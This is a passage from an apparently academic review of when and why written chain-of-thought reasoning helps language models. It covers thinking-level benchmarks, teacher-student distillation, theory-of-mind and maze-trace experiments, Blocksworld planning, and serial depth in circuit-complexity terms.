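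The problems rely mostly on common knowledge and are hard because each makes several demands at once. One is a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. In another, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code on its letterhead, and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. A good answer is that the meeting probably never took place, because ZIP codes began in 1963.

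Language models acted as judges and gave each answer a score $p$ between 0 and 1. For most problems, this score combined marks on several separate criteria. Patel and colleagues turned the scores into log-odds, after squeezing them slightly so that 0 and 1 stay finite:

$$y = \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}, \qquad p' = 0.998\,p + 0.001$$

They then fitted the equation

$$y_{ijk} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

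$\theta_i$ is the ability of test-taker $i$. The same model at two thinking levels counts as two test-takers. $b_j$ is the difficulty of problem $j$, and $a_j$ is how sharply the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones. $\gamma_k$ corrects for how lenient judge $k$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remaining error.

Ability is measured in logits. On a problem with $a_j = 1$, a test-taker whose ability equals the problem's difficulty would typically score 0.50, and one whose ability is one logit higher would score 0.73. Gains on this scale are not percentage points, so only their order can be compared with the earlier results. The scale accounts for difficulty, so gains on easy problems can be compared with gains on hard ones.

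Going from low to high thinking raised ability by 0.92 logits for Claude 4.6 Opus and 0.62 for GPT 5.4, but by only 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A further step to extra-high added only about 0.01 for GPT 5.4 Pro.

Going from low to medium thinking helped "spatial and intuitive" problems most (a gain of 0.42), followed by procedural and quantitative reasoning (0.37 each) and logical reasoning (0.31). Problems about meeting constraints gained 0.17. Going from medium to high added 0.26 for logical reasoning, 0.22 for quantitative reasoning and about 0.13 for spatial and intuitive problems. Over both steps, quantitative reasoning gained 0.59, logical reasoning 0.57, and spatial and intuitive problems roughly 0.55. These totals are approximate, because the averages may cover slightly different models at each step, but they show little sign that mathematics gains more than logical or spatial problems.

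The problems' writers also gave them descriptive labels. Every common label gained between low and high thinking, and knowledge labels gained about half as much as reasoning labels. "Intuitive" (+0.80) and "lateral thinking" (+0.72) were among the largest gains. The paper's chart of all the labels still uses figures from the May version, which were higher for these two, so it is a better guide to the order of the gains than to their size. In that chart, theory of mind (0.88) is above mathematics (0.78), and web search (0.38), geography (0.43) and chemistry (0.44) are near the bottom.

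The labels overlap, so this isn't strong evidence against the 2024 pattern, in which mathematics gained far more than anything informal. Patel and colleagues warn that one problem often has several labels, and that a spatial problem may also require world knowledge and careful reading. Half the problems are labeled "reasoning". Only 38 are labeled "intuitive", and some of those may gain because they involve a calculation or a set of constraints that the label doesn't cover. A reasonable conclusion is that a problem with informal content can still gain when it also has several requirements to coordinate.

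Even at a low thinking level, a model does some reasoning before it answers. Patel and colleagues also report a score with thinking off for one model, Gemma 4 31B. Its ability was −0.85 with thinking off and 0.17 at the medium level. That gain of about one logit is larger than the gain from low to high for any model they highlight. The first stretch of reasoning may therefore matter more than anything a larger budget adds. But this is a single overall figure, so it doesn't show which kinds of problem benefited.

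### Students that learned with and without reasoning

A comparison of two models is much more convincing when they differ only in whether they learned to reason. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs. One teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answered each training question twice, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. Copies of the same student model then learned from one set of answers or the other. The students had five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

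Boizard and colleagues used 18 benchmarks. Twelve of them form four groups, by subject and by whether the answer is open-ended or multiple-choice. The next table gives the gain from reasoning, in points, for student models trained on 1.3 million general questions.

| Benchmarks | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
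| Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

In models with 3 billion or more parameters, mathematics gained more than general tasks in both formats. At the two smallest sizes, the largest gains were on open-ended general tasks, such as finding answers in a passage or following formal instructions like a word limit.

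The table probably understates how much more mathematics gains from reasoning than other tasks do, because the teacher often wrote out its working for mathematics even with thinking off. In one published example, it evaluated a limit in 1,417 characters with thinking off, starting with a simplification, and in 11,225 with thinking on. By contrast, when asked with thinking off what the isolators in microwave antennas are made of, it answered in a single sentence. These examples suggest that the students without reasoning had still learned a short chain-of-thought for mathematics, while on many general questions they had learned to answer directly.

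On the other hand, scores on general multiple-choice questions had less room to improve. The 14-billion-parameter student without reasoning already got 82.3% of them right, compared with 53.6% on open-ended mathematics. Reasoning removed a little under half of the student's errors in both groups, but only about a quarter on general open-ended tasks.

Boizard and colleagues also argue that answer format, rather than subject, predicts whether reasoning is an efficient way to use computation to reach a given accuracy. Reasoning made answers about 7 times as long on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice ones, and the same computation could instead go toward a larger student without reasoning. On multiple-choice tasks, the larger student was usually the better use of it. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student without reasoning was about as accurate on general multiple-choice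 questions as a 3-billion-parameter student with it, but needed only a fifth of the training computation. On open-ended tasks, reasoning became competitive at 7 billion parameters. Further tests in law, programming and physics showed a similar division by format.

At 7 billion parameters, reasoning still raised accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics by 21.8 points, slightly more than on open-ended mathematics. Someone choosing a model on a fixed budget needs the cost result, but the accuracy gains are better evidence about what written reasoning does.

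A separate set of students learned only from 300,000 mathematics problems. The smallest scored 23.6 points lower on general open-ended tasks when it learned with reasoning than when it learned from the same problems without it. At 14 billion parameters, the drop was 1.6 points, and scores on general multiple-choice questions rose by 8.7 points. So learning to reason about mathematics could help a larger student with general questions, at least when it only had to choose among options. All these students learned by imitating a teacher, though, and reasoning learned through reinforcement learning may transfer differently.

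### Sentiment, beliefs and legal decisions

Studies of single informal tasks give mixed results. Several turn thinking on and off in the same model, so they can test whether the small gains in soft subjects come from comparing different models.

#### Classifying feelings

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, turned thinking on and off in seven models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, Amazon reviews into five grades, and social media posts into 27 emotions. The required format put the label before the explanation, so a model with thinking off had to give a label before writing any reasons. Scores are F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

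With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised F1 by an average of 0.5 points on the film reviews, 0.5 on the Amazon reviews and 4.3 on the emotions. On the film reviews, the models already scored between 94.8 and 98.2 without thinking. On the Amazon reviews, the changes ranged from −10.2 to +12.2. Six of the seven models improved on the emotions, and Magistral gained the most, rising from 22.0 to 38.0.

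The study's most striking result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on film reviews, but this compares two separate models. With examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3. R1 could evidently classify the reviews, so the gap without examples is poor evidence that reasoning harms such judgements.

Huang and Wang also read the models' outputs and found that, on clearly positive reviews, thinking models often dwelt on small complaints, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally reached the wrong verdict as a result. The same attention to detail helped when they had to tell disappointment from sadness. Both results look like effects of deliberation, which helps when the options are close but can hurt when the answer is plain. However, comparing 27 labels also gives a model more to keep track of, so the deliberation view isn't the only one that could explain the gain.

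#### Working out what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs nested up to four deep (such as what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks). ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Thinking can be turned on or off in two of the models tested.

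| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off and on (%) | Change | Qwen3-32B, off and on (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8, 48.1 | −7.7 | 58.6, 68.0 | +9.4 |
| ToMATO | 70.5, 64.8 | −5.7 | 73.2, 71.4 | −1.8 |
| ToMBench | 67.4, 72.9 | +5.5 | 75.4, 77.5 | +2.1 |

Many individual answers switched between right and wrong, which the net changes don't show. On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on, and 39 only with it off.

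Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes models fail at these tasks. When they raised o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is about 8,200 characters at a typical four characters per token. Some of the failures may therefore be responses that the limit cut off.

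Another of their experiments is consistent with either explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose to 70.6%, well above its score in either ordinary mode. Prompting Qwen3-32B to write out short steps with thinking off also helped, raising its score from 52.5% to 64.7%. Questions about nested beliefs therefore seem to benefit from written steps, as the object-placement stories did in 2024, and the losses occur when the reasoning is long.

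de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Claude classic psychological tests with thinking on and off. Both versions were perfect on the Sally-Anne test, in which a character looks for an object where she left it because she doesn't know that someone has moved it. On a test about recalling stories and following nested beliefs, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. On 14 altered versions of simple tasks, which the researchers wrote to trip models up, the averages were 0.71 and 0.50 out of 1. With so few items, a handful of answers could account for these differences.

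In one altered task, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reconsidered and said toys, since Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that thinking makes a model more reliable at finding answers it can already reach, and doubt that it adds a new kind of social reasoning.

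#### Legal decisions

The legal evidence is harder to use. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,389 Chinese legal documents on insider trading. They asked models to analyse each case with no further guidance, by following steps set by legal experts, or by following steps the model had first devised itself. The model's own steps consistently improved the analysis, while the experts' steps had mixed effects.

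Even the prompt without further guidance asked for a complete chain of reasoning, so the test has no direct-answer condition. It measures how many of the experts' steps a model reproduces and how highly a language model rates the logic. The results are evidence about how to guide a model's written legal reasoning, but they don't show whether the model would reach worse verdicts without writing out its reasoning.

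### What remains of the 2024 pattern

The tasks at the top of the 2024 pattern still gain more than others in models trained to reason. Calculation gains more than general tasks even when the student models share a teacher and a set of questions, provided the students are large enough, so differences between models can't explain this difference. The evidence for large gains on long counting and tracking tasks rests more on comparing o3-mini with GPT-4o, but those gains are so large that the change of model seems unlikely to account for all of them. Knowledge questions still tend to gain less, although reasoning can sometimes help a model recall a fact.

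The claim that few tasks outside mathematics and logic gain from reasoning holds up less well. Reasoning removed nearly half the errors of the largest student models on general multiple-choice questions, a category in which two of the three benchmarks test everyday reasoning. Most models that can turn thinking on or off were better at telling emotions apart with it on. The result depends on the model as well as the task, since the smallest student models lost accuracy on the same general questions. Among informal subjects, the evidence for a gain remains weakest for humour, sarcasm and judgements of cause.

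The division between formal and informal tasks therefore predicts the gains less well than it did in 2024. How much information a model has to hold and combine may predict them better. Tracking nested beliefs and choosing among 27 emotions are informal tasks, but they require a model to hold and combine more than deciding whether a film review is positive does. That would fit the stored-state view. Deliberation could also explain why close choices gain and obvious ones don't. Studies of checking, backtracking and open-ended writing test that explanation more directly than these scores can.

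None of this work repeats the full 2024 comparison on a strong reasoning model. The switch tests that measure accuracy cover a few informal tasks and mostly use small open models. GIM's budget comparisons start with models that are already reasoning.

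## The view that written steps store intermediate results

If the gain from chain-of-thought depends on how much information a model has to hold and combine, the model may hold that information in the written text, as the stored-state view proposes. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that remove some of the written steps or change a value halfway through.

### Plans without execution

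Sprague and colleagues tested whether written steps help a model set up a problem or work out the solution. They compared five conditions, with a few solved examples in every prompt. In one, the model answered directly, and in another it used ordinary chain-of-thought. In the other three, it first wrote a formal plan, then either stated the answer immediately, solved the plan step by step, or passed the plan to an external program to solve.

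For word problems, the plan was a short Python program, with a Python interpreter as the external solver. A plan for the concert problem would divide 48 by 1.2 without giving the result. For logic questions, the plan was a set of statements in formal logic, with Z3, an automated theorem prover, as the solver. When a solver could not run a plan, the researchers marked the answer wrong in mathematics and guessed at random in logic.

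The datasets were GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard, FOLIO and ContextHub, which states logic problems in everyday language. ContextHub's deductive questions ask what follows from given facts and rules, while its abductive questions work backwards from an outcome. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the published scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Plan, direct solution | Plan, stepwise solution | Chain-of-thought | Plan, external solver |
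|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26 | 28 | 78 | 83 | 81 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8 | 10 | 38 | 38 | 60 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44 | 53 | 61 | 61 | 84 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44 | 51 | 55 | 51 | 70 |
| FOLIO | 62 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 59 |

On GSM8K, a plan added about 2 points to direct answers, and solving the plan step by step added another 50. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case. With the Python interpreter running its plans, it scored 94.4%, so nearly all the plans must have been right. But when it had to answer immediately after writing a plan, it scored 42.2%, barely better than the 39.1% it managed with no plan at all. Solving the plan in steps brought it to 94.7%. (The prompts for the interpreter were slightly different, so the plans were similar but not identical.)

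This result is hard to explain if chain-of-thought mainly helps a model consider how to approach a problem, because the plan already laid out the approach. Writing the plan also gave the model many more forward passes before it answered, but its accuracy barely changed, which counts against the simplest form of the added-computation view.

Using an interpreter as an external solver was no better than chain-of-thought on GSM8K for the two stronger models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.1% with chain-of-thought and GPT-4o Mini scored 94.2%, both slightly above their scores with the interpreter. A capable model evidently makes few mistakes with small numbers once it writes out the steps. On GSM8K-Hard, which has larger numbers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.8% with chain-of-thought and 68.0% with the interpreter. Sprague and colleagues therefore call chain-of-thought "a poor (but universal) approximation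 to such solvers".

Arithmetic is only part of what makes GSM8K-Hard difficult, though. Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones, but Llama's score with the interpreter still fell from 94.4% to 68.0%. Some of the lost accuracy must come from worse plans, or from questions that stopped making sense when their numbers changed.

The logic results are less consistent. On the deductive ContextHub questions, a plan alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 23.0% with direct answers to 55.8%, which was most of its gain. On the abductive questions, a plan alone raised Mistral 7B's score from 21.7% to 46.9%, but the score fell to 38.3% when the model solved the plan in steps. Translating a logic puzzle into formal statements may already solve much of it, since this involves working out which rule applies to which fact. On FOLIO, no method made much difference on average. Depending on the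 model, the solver failed to run 17% to 47% of the FOLIO plans, so its low score mostly reflects the models' errors in writing the notation.

The case for execution is therefore strong in arithmetic but weaker in logic. The experiment also needs tasks with a formal plan, so it can't be repeated on commonsense questions, such as where along a river to hold a cup.

### Changing a number in the chain

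Models that need to write out the execution might be using any part of that text. To test whether the numbers themselves matter, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks with clear intermediate results.

One task was long multiplication, worked digit by digit with carries and then a sum of the partial products. The other was to find the path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, with the largest total. The standard method fills in the best total for reaching each cell. If $W_{i,j}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$, the best total is

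$$D_{i,j} = \max(D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

In one of their examples, the first row starts with 15 and 5, and the second with 41 and 61. The best totals for the first row are 15 and 20, and the first total in the second row is 15 + 41 = 56. The next total is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56, which makes 117. Each total depends on earlier ones, so a model that writes them down can look up the ones it needs.

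When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer multiplication problems directly, its accuracy began to drop when both numbers had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With chain-of-thought, it was almost perfect. They then deleted every word from the chains, including "carry" and "digit", leaving only numbers and symbols. A model trained on these chains did about as well as one trained on the full chains, and sometimes better.

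The results could also be stored in a form other than ordinary digits. In another version, a single special token stood for each digit-by-digit step, and the result was stored in a vector of zeros and ones, with ten positions for each digit of the number. For example, 47 has a one at position 7 (for the units) and another at position 14 (for the tens). Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication, but it fell by 9% on grids of four rows and five columns, where the stored numbers were larger.

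None of this shows that the model calculates from the stored values, since it might write them down but get the answer some other way. To check, the researchers changed one number in a chain the model had written, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one chain, for 8493 × 7, the model had correctly carried a 2 from 3 × 7. When they changed the carry to 4, the model answered 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is the error the false carry should produce.

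The continuation matched the predicted error in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems, and the match rate was higher on grids. The original numbers were still in the prompt, so the model could have recalculated the right value, but it usually worked from the altered one. This is the most direct evidence that a written value can be an input to later steps.

About half of the 2,616 failures were shortcuts, mostly in multiplication by 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, for example, a false carry of 9 changed the next digit, but the model still wrote the product correctly, apparently by copying 7967 and adding zeros. A model can write down an intermediate result and then not use it if there is an easier way to get the answer. In most of the other failures, the model added the partial products incorrectly or assembled a partial product that did not match its digits.

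Zhu and colleagues also looked for a limit on how much work a model can do between stored values. They merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, which cut the chain from 25 tokens to nine, so each step took up to three comparisons and additions instead of one. The model could still predict stored values of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger ones fell almost to zero. This fits the idea that one forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, and that writing down results divides a long calculation into pieces small enough for one pass.

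These results come from one small model, trained on a fixed procedure with up to 90,000 examples of each problem size. They show that tokens can work as variables, but not how much of an ordinary model's reasoning works this way. The words could be removed because the layout of the chain already showed which number was a carry. In a murder mystery, the intermediate result might be that the gardener had no motive, and deleting the words would delete the result. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues avoided GSM8K because it is hard to identify which tokens in ordinary solutions hold the intermediate results.

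### State that does not explain itself

Levy and colleagues develop the idea into a general account called State over Tokens. They compare the model to a person with a whiteboard and a memory that keeps resetting. They prefer this to the usual scratchpad analogy because a person with a scratchpad also remembers things, whereas a model has only the tokens.

Their main example is a function that produces the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

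$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The function writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, reading the whole list before it writes each new number. It calculates the last one as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. This calculation needs all the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't explain how the function got 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions.

A function that used a different formula could write the same list. For example, it could calculate 42 from the previous number alone, as 14 × 18 / 6. Another function could work out two numbers in each run and write down only the second, so some intermediate results would never appear. Levy and colleagues call it a misconception of completeness to believe that the text contains the whole process.

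They also describe a misconception of shared meaning. If the function adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one, the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The function still works, but a reader who takes the numbers literally will be wrong about every one. They suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something other than a change of mind.

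They leave open whether models use private codes like this. Models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, which may lead them to store information in words with roughly their usual meanings. The false-carry experiment is consistent with this, since the model treated a written 4 as a 4, but its training had always used digits in their ordinary sense.

The idea that written symbols can replace a worker's memory is much older than language models. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) described a "computer", which then meant a person who calculates, working with symbols on a tape. This person may stop at any time and forget everything, provided that he leaves "a note of instructions" explaining how to continue. Turing supposed that he does only one step at each sitting. The note must let him carry out that step and write the next note, so the note and the symbols on the tape together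 completely determine the state of the work.

Turing wanted a definite, physical replacement for the person's "state of mind", so that he could argue that a machine could do anything the person did. His account shows that a person can do a long calculation without remembering anything between steps. It also shows that the state of a calculation includes more than intermediate results. The tape might hold the partial products of a multiplication, but the person also needs to know which digit comes next.

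A language model, by contrast, has no separate note, so the same text has to hold both the results and a record of how far the work has got. The model can add to this text but can't erase it. Turing's steps are also tiny, such as changing a symbol, whereas a forward pass can do a good deal of computation before it produces a token, so far more of the process can go unrecorded.

Part of State over Tokens is true of any language model by construction. Only tokens pass from one run to the next, so anything a later run takes from an earlier one must be recoverable from the text. This applies to a reason for doubting a witness as much as to a carry in arithmetic. If "state" covers both, the stored-state view is compatible with the deliberation view, because deliberation would also have to leave its results in the text. The two views lead to different predictions only if the stored-state view is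 narrowed to the claim that the useful content is mainly intermediate results and a record of progress. The planning experiment and the false carries support this narrower claim, at least for calculation.

### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to write irrelevant steps often still benefit from writing them. If written steps help by storing results, this training should remove the benefit.

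They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, the models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it might explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. Here the estimate was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace lists every cell the algorithm adds or finishes with, along with both costs, so it is almost pure stored state.

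The researchers trained some models on correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces between problems, so each maze came with another maze's trace but kept its own correct path. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. All the models trained on mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved.

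| Model | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| From scratch | Cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same kind as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
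| Qwen3-8B | Cave-like, with loops | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces did as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. The difference was larger for models trained on mazes with loops. When tested on the same kind of maze, those trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. Reinforcement learning widened their lead on some mazes and narrowed it on others, but it did not make their traces any more valid.

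Levy and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use reasoning text in the way a reader would understand it. They would probably answer the objection by saying that a trace can look like nonsense and still store something useful, just as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 stores the Catalan numbers for a function that subtracts 10 from each.

That reply is sound in principle but doesn't fit this case well. A code works only if the symbols vary with what they encode. The researchers assigned the training traces to mazes at random, so training gave the models no reason to make a trace depend on its maze. The traces the models wrote looked as if they belonged to other mazes, and many began from the wrong cell or ran into a wall, which makes them a poor place to store facts about the maze being solved.

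Two other explanations seem more likely, though the accuracy scores don't distinguish between them. One is that the model keeps processing the maze, which is still in its input, while it writes the trace, and later passes can use the internal results of that processing whatever the trace contains. This would support the added-computation view. The other is that the benefit may come from training rather than from the tokens the model writes at test time. Even a trace from the wrong maze shows which cells are next to each other and how distances add up, and a model trained only on paths sees much less of this.

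For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the content of the trace mattered on at least one kind of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for this model as largely consistent with their main findings, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of the standard mazes. But training on paths alone raised it just as far. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy 21 points above the level reached with paths alone, and swapped traces added nothing. On cave-like mazes, both kinds of trace lowered accuracy, and swapped traces lowered it more. Qwen3-8B is much closer than the small models to the systems that show the general pattern of gains, but the researchers point out that it may have seen maze problems before.

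They also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. These models did worse than those trained only on correct traces, but accuracy recovered once nearly all the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible explanation is that a model learns how much to rely on its own trace. A trace that is always relevant is worth using, and a model can learn to ignore one that never is, but a trace that is relevant half the time is misleading.

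Even models trained on correct traces often found the right path after a faulty trace. On the longest problems in one test, only 51.8% of their correct answers followed a fully valid trace. The models may still have used the invalid traces, because a single wrong entry makes a trace of some 4,000 tokens invalid, and most of what it stores could still be right.

### Blocksworld and the limits of stored state

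A more practical objection concerns longer problems. If written steps store everything a model needs, the model should be able to continue for as long as a problem requires, so a method that works for three steps should also work for twenty. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this in Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about moving blocks into a required arrangement.

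In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. A solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The prompts showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks. The table lists percent accuracy on 261 of these problems for different kinds of prompt examples.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
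|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Solutions to general Blocksworld problems, without reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| The same, with the arrangement before and after every move | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| A general method: unstack everything, then rebuild | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| A method for exactly this kind of problem | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Showing the models a method helped a lot, but accuracy dropped steeply as the stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples rather than learning a general procedure.

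The third row is hard to explain on the stored-state view. The examples in that row included the full arrangement of blocks before and after each move, along with the reason the move was allowed. Models did almost no better with them than with plain solutions, and Claude 3 Opus did much worse. Showing the model what to do next did help. Models in the planning experiment had a correct plan but failed when they didn't write out its execution, so stored state may be necessary for a long calculation. It can't be sufficient, because models here often failed without a clear procedure even when examples showed them how to record every state.

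The fall in accuracy on taller stacks might still come from accumulated execution errors. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 98% per step, that is 94% for three steps and 67% for twenty.

Stechly and colleagues argue against this explanation with a separate test on arithmetic. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different operations can occur in such problems, and the model got all of them right when asked about each one separately. But it failed on long expressions, so they conclude that the model had failed to learn the algorithm from the examples, rather than accumulating errors.

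The test rules out mistakes in the arithmetic itself, but not in keeping track of the work. Simplifying a long expression also means finding the innermost bracket, putting the result back in the right place and copying everything else correctly. A model could do all 118 operations correctly and still make mistakes in these steps. The results on joining the last letters of words suggest a similar problem, because on longer lists the models' answers tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

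Chain-of-thought extended well to longer problems on only one task, following a coin through a series of flips. The examples involved just a few flips, yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. The model has to track a single fact, which side is up, and can restate it after each person's turn. A stack of blocks or a long expression requires tracking much more, so the stored-state view would predict this contrast if models are imperfect at updating what they store. Stechly and colleagues instead say that the coin task is very simple and requires little beyond counting.

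Later work supports the idea that keeping track is at least part of the problem. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that models struggled to keep accurate track of the blocks while carrying out their plans, and error rates rose under both chain-of-thought and a related method, Algorithm of Thoughts. The paper also argues that chain-of-thought follows a single path, while many planning problems require trying several and backing out of bad ones. This limitation can't explain the failures on simple stacks, which require no search, but it could matter a good deal on harder puzzles.

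Some reasoning models have since done much better on long tracking tasks, as o3-mini did on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. DeepSeek-R1's scores of zero there probably came from running out of usable output length, which suggests that a model can also fail at a long task because it has no room left to write down the state.

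## Why some tasks need written steps and others do not

A task's serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Simplifying 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)) has a serial depth of three, because the subtraction needs the result of the addition and the division needs the result of the subtraction. Dividing the work among more people doesn't reduce that depth. Following a coin through 31 turns is less sequential than it looks, because you can count the flips in any order and check whether the total is even.

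A model can do only a limited number of sequential operations in one forward pass. If a task needs more, the model has to guess or spread the work over several passes. This could explain why writing down intermediate results helps on some tasks and not on others.

### Five objects and six swaps

Suppose five boxes hold the objects A to E, and someone makes six swaps.

| Swap | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
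|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1. Boxes 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| 2. Boxes 2 and 4 | B | D | C | A | E |
| 3. Boxes 3 and 5 | B | D | E | A | C |
| 4. Boxes 1 and 4 | A | D | E | B | C |
| 5. Boxes 2 and 3 | A | E | D | B | C |
| 6. Boxes 4 and 5 | A | E | D | C | B |

Object A moves three times and ends up where it started. The fourth swap moves it only because the first two put it in box 4, so you can't tell what happens to A from the fourth swap alone.

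A model that answers directly has to work out the last row from the starting row and all six swaps in one pass. If it writes down the row after each swap, it can work out each new row from just the row above and the next swap. A hundred swaps would then take a hundred easy steps, because the latest row is the complete state and the model can ignore the earlier ones.

Combining swaps in parallel is faster than taking them one at a time. You could combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while one helper combines 3 with 4 and another combines 5 with 6. Two more rounds of combining give the overall result, so six swaps take three rounds. Sixty-four swaps take six rounds, and a thousand take ten. The serial depth is much smaller than the number of swaps, but it still grows as the list gets longer, while the number of layers stays fixed.

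This growth seems unavoidable only when there are five or more objects. A known method reduces the problem for four objects to a fixed number of rounds of counting. Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem for five objects is as hard as any that a circuit can solve with this kind of slowly growing depth.

### What each number of steps makes possible

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer processes every position in the text at once. A transformer that answers immediately can do work that splits into many parts handled in parallel over a fixed number of rounds, such as counting. A handful of written steps adds almost nothing, but if the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the problem, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of possible states. Tracking the swaps is one example, since the five objects have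 120 possible arrangements. With still more steps, a transformer can do anything an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time.

The precise versions of these claims compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Let $n$ be the length of the problem. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as $n$ grows and a size that grows no faster than some power of $n$. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (which checks whether more than half its inputs are 1), and all except NOT can take any number of inputs. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows the depth to grow in proportion to $\log n$, but each gate takes at most two inputs. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional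 to $\log n$, and $\mathsf{P}$ those it can solve in a time that is at most some power of $n$. Each class contains the one before it:

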